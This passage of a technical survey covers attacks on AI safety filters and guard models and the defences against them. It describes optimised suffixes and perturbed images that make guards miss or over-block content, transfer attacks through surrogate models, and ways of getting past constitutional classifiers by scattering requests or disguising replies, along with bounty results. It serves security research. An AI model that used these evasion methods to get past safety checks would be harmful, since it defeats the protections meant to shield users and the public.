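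These raters can fail without any attack. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens of output, the models used every token on reasoning and returned no score for any of 100 prompts. A system that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let all of those prompts through. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

### Making harmless requests look unsafe

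An attacker can also push the margin the other way, so that a filter blocks other users' harmless text. A stricter threshold makes this easier. A harmless request with a score of 0.01 has a margin of −4.6 at a threshold of 0.5, but only −2.4 at a threshold of 0.1, so the attacker needs just over half the shift.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who can insert a short text into someone else's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template the victim's software adds to every message. The same text had to work on requests the attacker had never seen. Their main attack used GCG, a gradient-based method, to make "unsafe" the guard's most likely answer, and penalised text that was long or resembled known harmful content. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' requests.

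The search started from openly harmful text and shortened it. The example Zhang and colleagues print is a meaningless string containing fragments of alarming words. Such a string would look strange to anyone who inspected the template, but it contains no harmful request.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that swaps words at random and needs no gradients. In another attack, they changed the model instead of the input. Fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 corrupted examples made it refuse 78% of harmless requests. All of these attacks require access that an ordinary user doesn't have. Someone who can edit a victim's files could also break the software, though Zhang and colleagues argue that false refusals are harder to notice.

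Guards that accept images are easier to reach, because an attacker can publish an altered picture and wait for people to use it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images, limiting the change to each pixel so that the changes were too small to see. The attack is gradient-based and white-box, close to Carlini and Wagner's original setting. The attacker can't know what a user will ask about the picture, and optimising the guard's answer to a few sample questions may not work for others. Shi and colleagues therefore also moved the guard's internal representation of each image towards those of many unsafe images. The attack succeeded 78–84% of the time on four guard models, with questions the attacker hadn't seen.

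### Earlier attacks on toxicity classifiers

Most of these weaknesses had appeared years earlier in classifiers for abusive comments. Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched one called Perspective in 2017. Within weeks, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it by hand, without gradients, for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's website, with toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and misspelled or broke up the offensive words. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

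Hosseini and colleagues also negated the insults, and the scores hardly changed. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and adding "not" before "stupid" lowered the score only to 83%. All nine negated phrases still scored at least 65%. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) found in *Not-in-Perspective* that Perspective still had this problem. Their remedy scores the negated part of a sentence without the "not" and, if that score s is high, replaces it with 1 − s.

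Gradient-based attacks on Perspective needed a substitute model because Google doesn't publish the weights. According to Alexiou and Mertoguno, Jain and colleagues trained a small network on Perspective's scores and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on it. In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues used HotFlip on their own toxicity classifier, then trained another network to imitate HotFlip's choices. This network was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip. On 136 toxic comments, it lowered Perspective's average score from 0.9 to 0.67 with about five character changes per comment.

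Gil and colleagues report that 42% of the comments lost their "toxic" label, but they considered a comment toxic only if it scored above 0.7, and they counted those that became "uncertain" as successes. Altering comments this way made little difference to people, who judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

Later classifiers did no better. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) used greedy search instead of gradient descent to choose word replacements. Their attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against classifiers that assign several labels at once.

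### Do filters respond to wording or to intent?

A common explanation for these failures is that filters rely on surface features, such as particular words, spellings and styles, and not on what the writer wants. If so, rewording a text without changing its meaning should often change the verdict, while a small edit that changes the meaning often should not. Perspective made both kinds of error, missing misspelled insults and flagging negated ones.

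Modern guard models show some of the same behaviour. Granite Guardian flagged disguised but harmless prompts and missed a familiar template once the wording changed. Text unrelated to the request can also change a guard's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle? (2025)* tested guards on prompts accompanied by retrieved documents, with no attacker involved. Adding five harmless documents changed about 14% of the verdicts on prompts, and harmless Wikipedia text tended to shift verdicts towards "safe".

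The success of optimised suffixes is much weaker evidence for this explanation, although researchers often cite it. An optimiser searches for the most damaging change, not a typical one. Suppose a filter responds almost entirely to meaning, and a random extra token usually moves its margin by about one logit in either direction. If these effects follow a bell curve, the best of 128,000 tokens would move the margin by more than 4 logits, enough to lower a prompt's score from 0.95 to below a threshold of 0.5. A filter can therefore respond to meaning nearly all the time and still fail against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

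Leong's results fit this account better than the idea that the filter only matches suspicious words. Optimised suffixes fooled the DeBERTa filter on 47 of 100 prompts, but repeated rewording fooled it on only one of 30. If the filter only matched words, rewording should have worked far more often.

**Unnatural input.** Suffixes are gibberish, unlike anything in the filters' training data, which may explain some of the filters' failures but not all of them. Leong compared optimised suffixes with random ones of the same length. The disagreement monitor flagged 75.5% of the optimised suffixes and 12.2% of the random ones, so strangeness alone has a much smaller effect. Strangeness also can't explain why guards missed 30% of the indirect requests that Bassani and Sanchez wrote in ordinary English. It is a better explanation for their results with encoded text, because most of the guards couldn't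 understand that text and so had no access to its meaning, whatever features they relied on.

**Model size.** The frontier models that recognised Leong's attacked prompts are far larger than the DeBERTa filter, but the attack also didn't target them, so size may not explain the difference. Llama Guard 3 has about 90 times as many parameters as the DeBERTa filter, and none of 50 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa transferred to it. Yet when Bassani and Sanchez optimised against Llama Guard 3 directly, a single token defeated it on 54% of prompts.

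Larger guard models aren't consistently better than smaller ones in the same family. Young found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and the 8-billion-parameter version only 21.8%. But the smaller model also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, so much of the difference may come from how readily each model labels prompts unsafe. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the smaller model missed more prompts with typos than the larger one did, but fewer with one optimised token.

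**Training data** probably explains more than size does. Guards tend to do well on the kinds of attack in their training data and badly on new ones, as Granite Guardian's results with the reworded template suggest. This is compatible with the surface-feature explanation, because a model trained on a narrow set of examples can do well by learning their wording. Language has a similar effect. GPT-4o mini rated 41 of Leong's 49 attacked prompts at least 0.5 in English but only 31 in Spanish, although the meaning was supposed to be the same.

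A filter's vulnerability to attack can be concentrated in one small part of the network. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) examined the attention heads of several toxicity classifiers, which are components that pass information between tokens. Switching off a single head restored up to 70.4 percentage points of accuracy under attack in one classifier and 37.3 points in Llama Guard 2, with almost no loss on ordinary text. In these cases the rest of the network must still have contained enough information to recognise the harmful text, so the filter hadn't simply failed to learn what harm looks like. These figures come from the most favourable cases, and an attacker who knew that the head was off could search for a different weakness.

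A prompt's text doesn't always reveal the user's intent. A security auditor and a thief can ask how a company protects its vendor database in exactly the same words. Even a perfect reading of the question would not show which of them asked it, and a verdict that is right for one would be wrong for the other. Several of the professional requests that guards missed in Young's tests may be of this kind. More information about the user or the rest of the conversation might help with these requests, but a better reading of the prompt alone would not.

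## Attacking a filter whose weights are hidden

The Carlini–Wagner attack needs gradients, which an attacker can't compute directly when the filter's weights are private. The attacker can instead run the attack on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights they have, and submit the finished text to the real filter. This works only if the text transfers, meaning that it also fools a model it wasn't built for. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes such attacks from black-box attacks that query the target repeatedly to guide the search. A pure transfer attack sends the target nothing until the text is finished, so the operator has no suspicious run of queries to notice.

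### Why a larger lead should help

The test of defensive distillation showed that a larger κ helps adversarial images transfer from one model to another, because it leaves room for the models' decision boundaries to differ. How much it helps depends on how similar the models' gradients are.

In the earlier linear example, the surrogate's gradient was (3, 4), the source class led by 5 logits, and the smallest successful change was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose three other models start with the same lead of 5 but have gradients that point in different directions:

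| Target model's gradient | Gap closed by the surrogate's smallest example | κ needed on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4.8 of 5 logits | 0.21 |
| (5, 0) | 3 of 5 logits | 3.33 |
| (4, −3) | none | no value works |

A direct attack can fool each of the three models with a change of length 1. The first needs only a slightly larger κ, while the second needs a change two-thirds longer than the original. On the third, the change runs parallel to the boundary, so making it longer doesn't help. A larger κ can therefore make up for a difference in direction only if the two gradients still point partly in the same direction.

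Carlini and Wagner got nearly every example to transfer between two MNIST networks at a κ of about 20. The conditions were favourable because the networks had the same design and similar training data, and because the attack could increase the size of a change to an image by any amount.

In text, raising κ can't increase the lead smoothly, because replacing a word changes the logits in a jump. In the one-word review, replacing "awful" with "mediocre" put "positive" ahead by 4.5 logits. An attack that works with real words would return "mediocre" for any κ from 0 to 4.5, and would have to change another word for a higher κ. Each extra change may alter the meaning or exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. If the attack rounds to real words only at the end, rounding can eliminate the lead.

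Wang and colleagues tried values of κ from 0 to 15 in SemAttack and settled on 0 or 1. Larger values changed a much greater share of the words but hardly affected the targeted success rate. They attacked BERT directly, so the results don't show whether a larger κ would help text transfer to other models.

### Transfer between text classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether sentences T3 added to fool BERT would also fool SAM, an older kind of text classifier, and vice versa. The targeted attack had to make the classifier rate a Yelp review at the opposite end of the scale.

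| Model tested | Text built on | T3 | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| BERT | SAM | 49.9% | 21.8% |
| SAM | SAM | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| SAM | BERT | 51.6% | 33.3% |

T3's success rate against BERT fell by half when BERT's weights were hidden and the adversarial text was generated against SAM instead. The remaining rate is still high for an attack that must produce one particular wrong answer. The two attacks had nearly equal success rates with access to the weights, but their rates differed widely without it, so an attack's direct success rate is a poor guide to how well it transfers.

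The untargeted success rates overstate the attack's effect because they count every wrong rating, including errors the model makes without an attack. T3 reached 68.6% on BERT with text from SAM, but BERT already got 29.7% of the reviews wrong with no attack.

Transfer worked much better between models of the same design. In T3's question-answering test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 81.2% of the time on unaltered passages and 29.3% under direct attack. Adversarial text built using another BERT model reduced the figure to 32.3%, while text built using BiDAF, an older design, reduced it only to 52.8%.

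The highest transfer rate comes from SemAttack. Wang and colleagues built examples on BERT for SNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and tried them on the largest version of DeBERTa without querying it first. Examples made with typos succeeded in 90.5% of untargeted attacks and 65.5% of targeted ones. DeBERTa's size didn't protect it, since a smaller version resisted the examples about equally well.

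The typo attack's 90.5% transfer rate to DeBERTa probably covers only the texts that had already fooled BERT, since the attack fooled BERT itself only 21.2% of the time. If so, it fooled DeBERTa on about 19% of the original texts. The version of SemAttack that combined all three lists of substitutes had a lower transfer rate, 82.7%, but it fooled BERT 92.6% of the time. By the same calculation, it would fool DeBERTa on about 77% of the original texts, which would make it much stronger than the typo attack.

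High transfer can also mean that the edit changed the right answer. If a new word stops one sentence from following from the other, every good model should change its label, and the test will count each change as a success. This is a serious possibility for word substitutions in the SNLI sentences, which averaged only seven words after alteration, but less so for typos. In image research, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly argues that the usual test can overestimate genuine transfer because it accepts any wrong label and allows fairly large changes to the pixels.

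It is also unclear what makes a good surrogate. On Yelp, examples SemAttack generated against a self-attention LSTM (the same kind of model as SAM) fooled BERT 70.0% of the time, but examples generated against BERT fooled the LSTM only 30.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacking a more robust surrogate produces examples that transfer better. But a robust model is also harder to fool, which would produce the same imbalance. T3 showed almost no imbalance between the same two kinds of model, so the imbalance must depend partly on the attack.

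A fairer test would vary the surrogate and keep the targets mostly the same. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) did roughly this with 68 image classifiers trained to resist attack. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction.

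An attacker who can see the target's scores can also train a surrogate to imitate them. In another SemAttack test, a surrogate learned from BERT's output probabilities on Yelp. Targeted examples built on the surrogate fooled BERT 72.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the direct attack. BERT-Attack, which queries the target for scores instead of building a surrogate, did about as well, at 71.1%.

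### A safety classifier inside the language model

A chat model with safety training also has to decide which requests to refuse. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, hypothesise that this training embeds a safety classifier that occupies only part of the network. Their first evidence came from five open models, where the vectors for safe and unsafe requests were more clearly separated in the middle layers than in the last layer. They suggest that later layers add information for other tasks, which blurs the distinction.

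To approximate the classifier, they kept only a model's first few layers and trained a small linear head to predict from the last token's vector whether the full model would refuse. They trained it on the model's actual behaviour, including its mistakes, because the aim was to copy the model's decisions.

They measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. With as little as 20% of the layers, the best copies scored above 0.8. The copies achieved part of this score by learning the style of the test prompts. One copy of Google's Gemma scored 0.9 with about 20% of the layers on the prompt collection it had trained on, but needed about 50% to reach the same score on another collection.

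The copies differed more from the full models under attack than on ordinary requests. When the team ran GCG on the full models and gave the successful prompts to the copies, copies with less than half of the layers often did not make the same mistakes. On Llama 2, the transfer rate exceeded 90% only once the copy had more than half of the layers. Two classifiers can therefore agree on ordinary requests and still have different weaknesses.

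The team then reversed the test and attacked the copies. Prompts built on a copy with half of Llama 2's layers made the full model comply 70% of the time, compared with 22% for a direct attack. The comparison may overstate the benefit of using the copy, because the 70% is a share of the adversarial prompts made on the copy and may leave out attempts that failed there. In both cases, success meant only that the model didn't refuse, so its answer might still have been useless.

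Attacking half the model works better than attacking all of it, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute to the difference in objectives. The direct attack tries to make the model begin its reply with a particular sentence, although many other replies would also count as compliance. The attack on the copy only has to change one verdict from "refuse" to "comply", much like an attack on a two-label filter. The gain also depends on how much room the direct attack leaves for improvement. On Qwen 2.5 and IBM's Granite, the direct attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same prompts.

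These results show that a surrogate can be much smaller than its target, and that a direct attack's failure may reflect the attack's objective more than the model. An outsider can't use this method on a closed model, because building the surrogate requires the model's own weights.

### Inputs transfer better than internal changes

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, whereas attacks on its internal representations usually can't. They start from the premise that two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

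Suppose network A reduces a text to two internal numbers, a and b, and outputs 3a + 4b. Network B stores the same information as (b, −a) and outputs 4 times its first number minus 3 times its second, which is 4b + 3a. The two networks give the same output for every text, so any altered text that fools one fools the other. But if an attacker directly adds 0.6 to the first stored number and 0.8 to the second, A's output rises by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while B's stays the same because 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

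The mismatch is more reliable in real networks, which store thousands of numbers. Gupta and colleagues prove that if B's representation is a random rotation of A's, the best internal attack on A is as likely to push B the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect on B is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on A, where H is the number of stored values. With 4,096 values, that is just over 1%.

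The team found the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the image transferred between classifiers, but changes to the inner layers mostly didn't. For language models, they optimised vectors to go in front of a request, much as the embedding attacks described earlier do. The vast majority of these vectors failed on independently developed models, even when they had the right length for the new model.

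The vectors did transfer within one family. The team made 13 models by saving Llama 3 at different stages of further training on three datasets, and vectors built on one model often worked equally well on another. The models' internal vectors for the same text pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

This is consistent with the results on safety classifiers, because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used internal vectors to choose their changes but changed only the text, and their surrogate consisted of the target's own layers. The theory also doesn't guarantee that text will transfer well, since the proof of perfect transfer assumes that two networks give identical outputs for every input, and real models don't. When Gupta and colleagues optimised text on pairs of models that accept images, a single text's success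 rate on other models ranged from 0 to 100%, and tended to be higher on those built around the same language model.

Images given to such models behave more like internal changes, because each model converts images into vectors in its own way. Gupta and colleagues think this is why two earlier studies found that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests had little or no effect on others.

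### Why suffixes transfer

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) recounts three of the older theories of transfer, which come mostly from image research. Tramèr and colleagues identified properties of the data that lead to transfer in simple models. Demontis and colleagues pointed to the models' complexity and the similarity of their gradients, which varied in the linear example above. Ilyas and colleagues argued that different models learn the same "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can disrupt.

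Ball and colleagues looked for an explanation specific to language models. For each of four chat models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the suffixes on the other requests. They also computed each model's "refusal direction", the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier research had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it suppresses refusals.

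The best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal vector away from refusal. An increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. The same increase in similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was built for multiplied the odds by at most 1.9.

These figures describe transfer between requests on one model, and the evidence on transfer between models is more limited. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted which ones succeeded. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to find any significant effect.

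The finding is also only a partial explanation. We would expect a suffix that stops a model from refusing to move it away from its refusal direction, so the push describes how a successful suffix works on the target. It doesn't explain why a suffix optimised on one model should push a different model the same way. Shared features could explain that, but Ball and colleagues didn't test the idea. An attacker also can't measure the push on a closed model, because that requires the model's internal vectors.

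### What an operator can infer

Hiding a filter's weights prevents the direct attack, but the protection this gives depends on which surrogates an attacker can get. An operator who has fine-tuned a public model should assume that a close surrogate is already available. The results within the Llama 3 family suggest that even attacks on internal vectors can survive moderate further training, and text attacks face fewer obstacles to transfer. A filter with its own design and training data is probably safer from examples crafted on other models, though the SemAttack results show that a different design doesn't guarantee protection.

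The operator has the weights and can attack the filter directly, which is usually a harder test than transferring examples from another model. The operator should still test transfer too, because direct attacks can miss weaknesses. Defensive distillation resisted several direct attacks but failed against transferred examples, and Llama 2 complied more often with prompts built using half of its layers than with prompts built using the full model.

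Testing every possible surrogate isn't feasible, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using a selection, some similar to the target and some very different. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs internally. CKA may be a rough guide, since Gupta and colleagues found values as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models, about the same as within the Llama 3 family.

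A test in which nothing transfers does not show that a filter is safe from transfer attacks. None of the 50 suffixes that Leong took from a DeBERTa filter worked on Llama Guard 3, but with a sample that small, the true transfer rate could still be as high as about 7%. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who submitted 20 such texts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. The result also applies only to that surrogate and attack.

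## Defences and how well they hold under test

Hiding a filter's weights makes attacks less convenient but doesn't fix the filter's mistakes. Researchers have tried to fix them, mostly by changing the filter's training data. Nearly all of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but few of those tests included an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

### Training on altered embeddings

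Adversarial training repeats two steps. The inner step searches for the change to a prompt that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the model handles the changed prompt correctly. On images, this was the one approach that Athalye and colleagues couldn't break in 2018. On text, the inner step is very slow. Nasr and colleagues note that the standard version of GCG tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps to optimise one 20-token suffix, or 256,000 trials for a single training prompt.

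Embedding-space training, also known as continuous adversarial training, skips the search for tokens. In the form that Fu and Wang describe, the inner step takes a harmful request x and looks for the change δ that maximises

log p(y | E(x) + δ), with no token's embedding moving by more than ε

where E(x) is the list of the request's embeddings and y is a harmful answer. Gradient methods do this quickly because the result never has to match a real token. The outer step then adjusts the weights to minimise

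−α · log[ p(ỹ | E(x) + δ) / p(y | E(x) + δ) ] − log p(a | q)

where ỹ is a safe reply. The first part teaches the model to prefer the safe reply even when the embeddings have changed. The second part keeps it giving good answers a to ordinary questions q, and α sets the balance. Fu and Wang trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters this way in under 17 minutes each.

This objective closely resembles the margin loss. In a guard model with a one-token verdict, y would be "safe" and ỹ "unsafe", and the logarithm of the ratio would equal the gap between the two logits. Fu and Wang also cut the loss off at a set point, much as κ does.

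It isn't obvious that this training should help against text, and in the HotFlip tests, training on altered embeddings worked much less well than training on real altered text. Fu and Wang studied the question in a model simple enough for a proof, a linear transformer that sees N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker may shift the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding changes of size ε, the error under attack is at most of the order of

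(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers this limit, so training on embeddings can protect against attacks on the inputs themselves. But ε hardly matters until it is close to σ_min. If σ_min were 1, an ε of 0.05, which Fu and Wang used on real models, would change the denominator by less than 0.001%. The proof also treats inputs as continuous numbers, not words. The theorem explains how protection could carry over to text but doesn't predict how much.

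The experiments on real chat models are more informative. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the chat model's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
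| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

GCG was less effective against every model after training, but the models were also less useful. Mistral resisted nearly all the attacks but lost most of the comparisons it had won before.

Because the formula favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally, Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven singular values. Vicuna's win rate recovered to 65.1%, with GCG success at 16.4%, but Llama 3.1's win rate fell further, to 29.7%. They conclude that the penalty improves the trade-off. However, when they varied the penalty's weight, GCG's success on Vicuna ranged between 12% and 30% with no clear trend. This makes their conclusion less certain, since differences of a few points between the two methods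 may be noise.

### Adapters inside a guard model

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, tried to repair existing guards without retraining them. They compared original and attacked texts across the 32 layers of Llama Guard and found that their representations already differed at the embedding layer and that the difference grew with depth. In their account, noise enters early, roughly 20 layers amplify it, and the model's attention then spreads away from the words that matter.

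Their measurements fit this account only loosely. When they read the verdict at each layer, the original and attacked versions gave the same probabilities up to layer 27 and diverged only in the last five layers. A hidden drift could build up over many layers before it affects the verdict, but the gap at the embedding layer is weak evidence of one, since different words always have different embeddings.

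The repair is a small network, called an adapter, that adds a correction to the embeddings x:

x̃ = x + γ · W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

W₁ reduces each vector from 4,096 numbers to 512, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The factor γ starts close to zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before. Other added parts adjust the attention scores in every fifth layer and smooth abrupt changes between neighbouring positions in the first few layers. Training updates only the new parts and uses 600 examples, half of them attacked. These parts increase the guard's parameter count by less than 0.1% and its delay by about 2%.

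The table shows the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, averaged over 12 kinds of attack.

| Test set | Attacked, no adapters | Attacked, with adapters | Unaltered, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.8% | 94.2% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2.0% | 92.3% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22.2% | 86.8% | 92% |

Without adapters, Llama Guard 3 scored 100% on unaltered text, but its own output had helped determine the correct labels. Lv and colleagues accepted a label when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check all agreed. Most of the improvement under attack came from the adapter after the embeddings, which alone raised average accuracy over five attacks on BeaverTails from about 6% to 66%. Adding the attention corrections raised it to 97%. Attacks that rewrite whole sentences remained the hardest to defend against, with accuracy as low as 66% on AdvBench.

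These figures describe known attacks, since the training examples came from the same three collections as the tests and covered the same broad types of attack. Lv and colleagues report no attack designed against the adapters, though an attacker with the weights could compute gradients through them as easily as through the rest of the guard. The guard may also have learned to treat strange text as unsafe, as Granite Guardian apparently did, and the results don't show how often it flags harmless text altered in the same ways.

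### Proving that a filter has no hole

A mathematical proof could show that a filter is safe, which a failed attack can't do. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) made such proofs manageable by examining only the filter's last step. By that point the network has turned the whole text into a single vector x, and the filter computes its score as σ(w·x + b), where σ here is the sigmoid function, w is a list of weights and b is a constant.

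One way to test a filter is to draw a box around the vectors of known harmful texts by setting a lower and an upper limit for each number in the vector. The filter passes if every point in the box scores above the threshold, so it is enough to check the point with the lowest score. The score rises with numbers that have a positive weight and falls with those that have a negative weight, so it is lowest at the corner where the first group is at its lower limits and the second is at its upper limits. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so if that corner is above the threshold, the whole box is.

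Suppose x has two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. Two harmful texts at (1, 0) and (3, 3) have logits of 2 and 3 and scores of 0.88 and 0.95, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks both. The smallest box around them has its lowest logit, −1, at the corner (1, 3). The score there is 0.27, so the box contains a point that the filter doesn't block, even though it blocks both texts.

Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts for three classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They rotated each box to fit its points more tightly and also tried smaller boxes around clusters of similar texts. Every arrangement they tested contained a hole, including those for the Llama classifier, which had labelled 98.5% of 200 test texts correctly.

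A hole in a box may not correspond to anything a person could write, because the worst corner combines extreme values that may never occur together in a real text, and nobody can convert the vector at that corner back into words. But some real texts do get through. When the team ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A single box around all the texts was therefore certain to contain a hole, and running the classifiers alone would have revealed it.

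Even if the check had passed, the proof would have applied to only 23% of the harmful texts that the team had set aside, because the rest fell outside the single Llama box. It would also have covered only the final layer, not the many layers that turn text into a vector.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds and calculated how much of each cloud lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. These percentages describe typical harmful texts, while an attacker looks for unusual ones that score below the threshold.

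### Filters trained from a written policy

Anthropic's defences have had the most human testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written policy, or constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the policy blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then adds translations, paraphrases and versions that imitate known jailbreaks. If a new threat appears, they can edit the policy and generate new training data.

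Two filters learn from these examples, one for prompts and one for answers. After every token, the answer filter predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop mid-sentence.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safety filter, with rewards of up to $15,000. The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no entry drew out answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One entry had seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered.

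The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. An updated version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without filters. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the updated version with the low refusal rate. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on this generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

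Cunningham and colleagues continued the attacks and found that an attacker could get past separate filters for prompts and answers by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model reply in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a difficult science test, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

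The team's remedy was the exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together. They compared systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
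| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The number of vulnerabilities found per query halved, but this is based on very few vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so finding two could easily be luck. The third row is better evidence, because it records five vulnerabilities where the old rate would have produced nearly eleven, though the team had changed the questions and rewards by then. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

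The final system adds a linear probe, which applies a weighted sum and a sigmoid to vectors that the guarded model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over a sliding window of tokens in training to keep one odd token from getting a whole answer flagged. According to a summary by United Nations University, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, where it contributes 55% of the final score and a separate classifier contributes 45%. The two work better together than either does alone, possibly because a disguised request that confuses the separate classifier must still make sense to the model that answers it.

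The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used about 50% more than the older filters, so if those added 23.7% to the computation needed, the final system adds roughly 1%. It also refuses far fewer harmless requests. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

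This is stronger evidence than a fixed set of old attacks can give, because paid attackers had time to adapt to what they saw. However, it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers also worked by submitting queries, so it does not test how well the classifiers would resist someone who had their weights.

### Guards that reason before they label

Lin and colleagues trained Reflect-Guard, a version of Llama Guard 3, to write a short analysis before its verdict. It made its largest gains on disguised requests, such as those framed as fiction or role-play. Lin and colleagues also compared several versions to measure how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

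| Version | Harmful prompts caught | Alarms that were correct | Disguised harmful prompts caught | JailbreakBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.3% | 91.9% | 51.3% | 89.7% |
| Told to reason, no training | 65.1% | 91.6% | 48.7% | 89.7% |
| Trained on labels only | 85.3% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Trained on analyses and labels | 86.3% | 82.1% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

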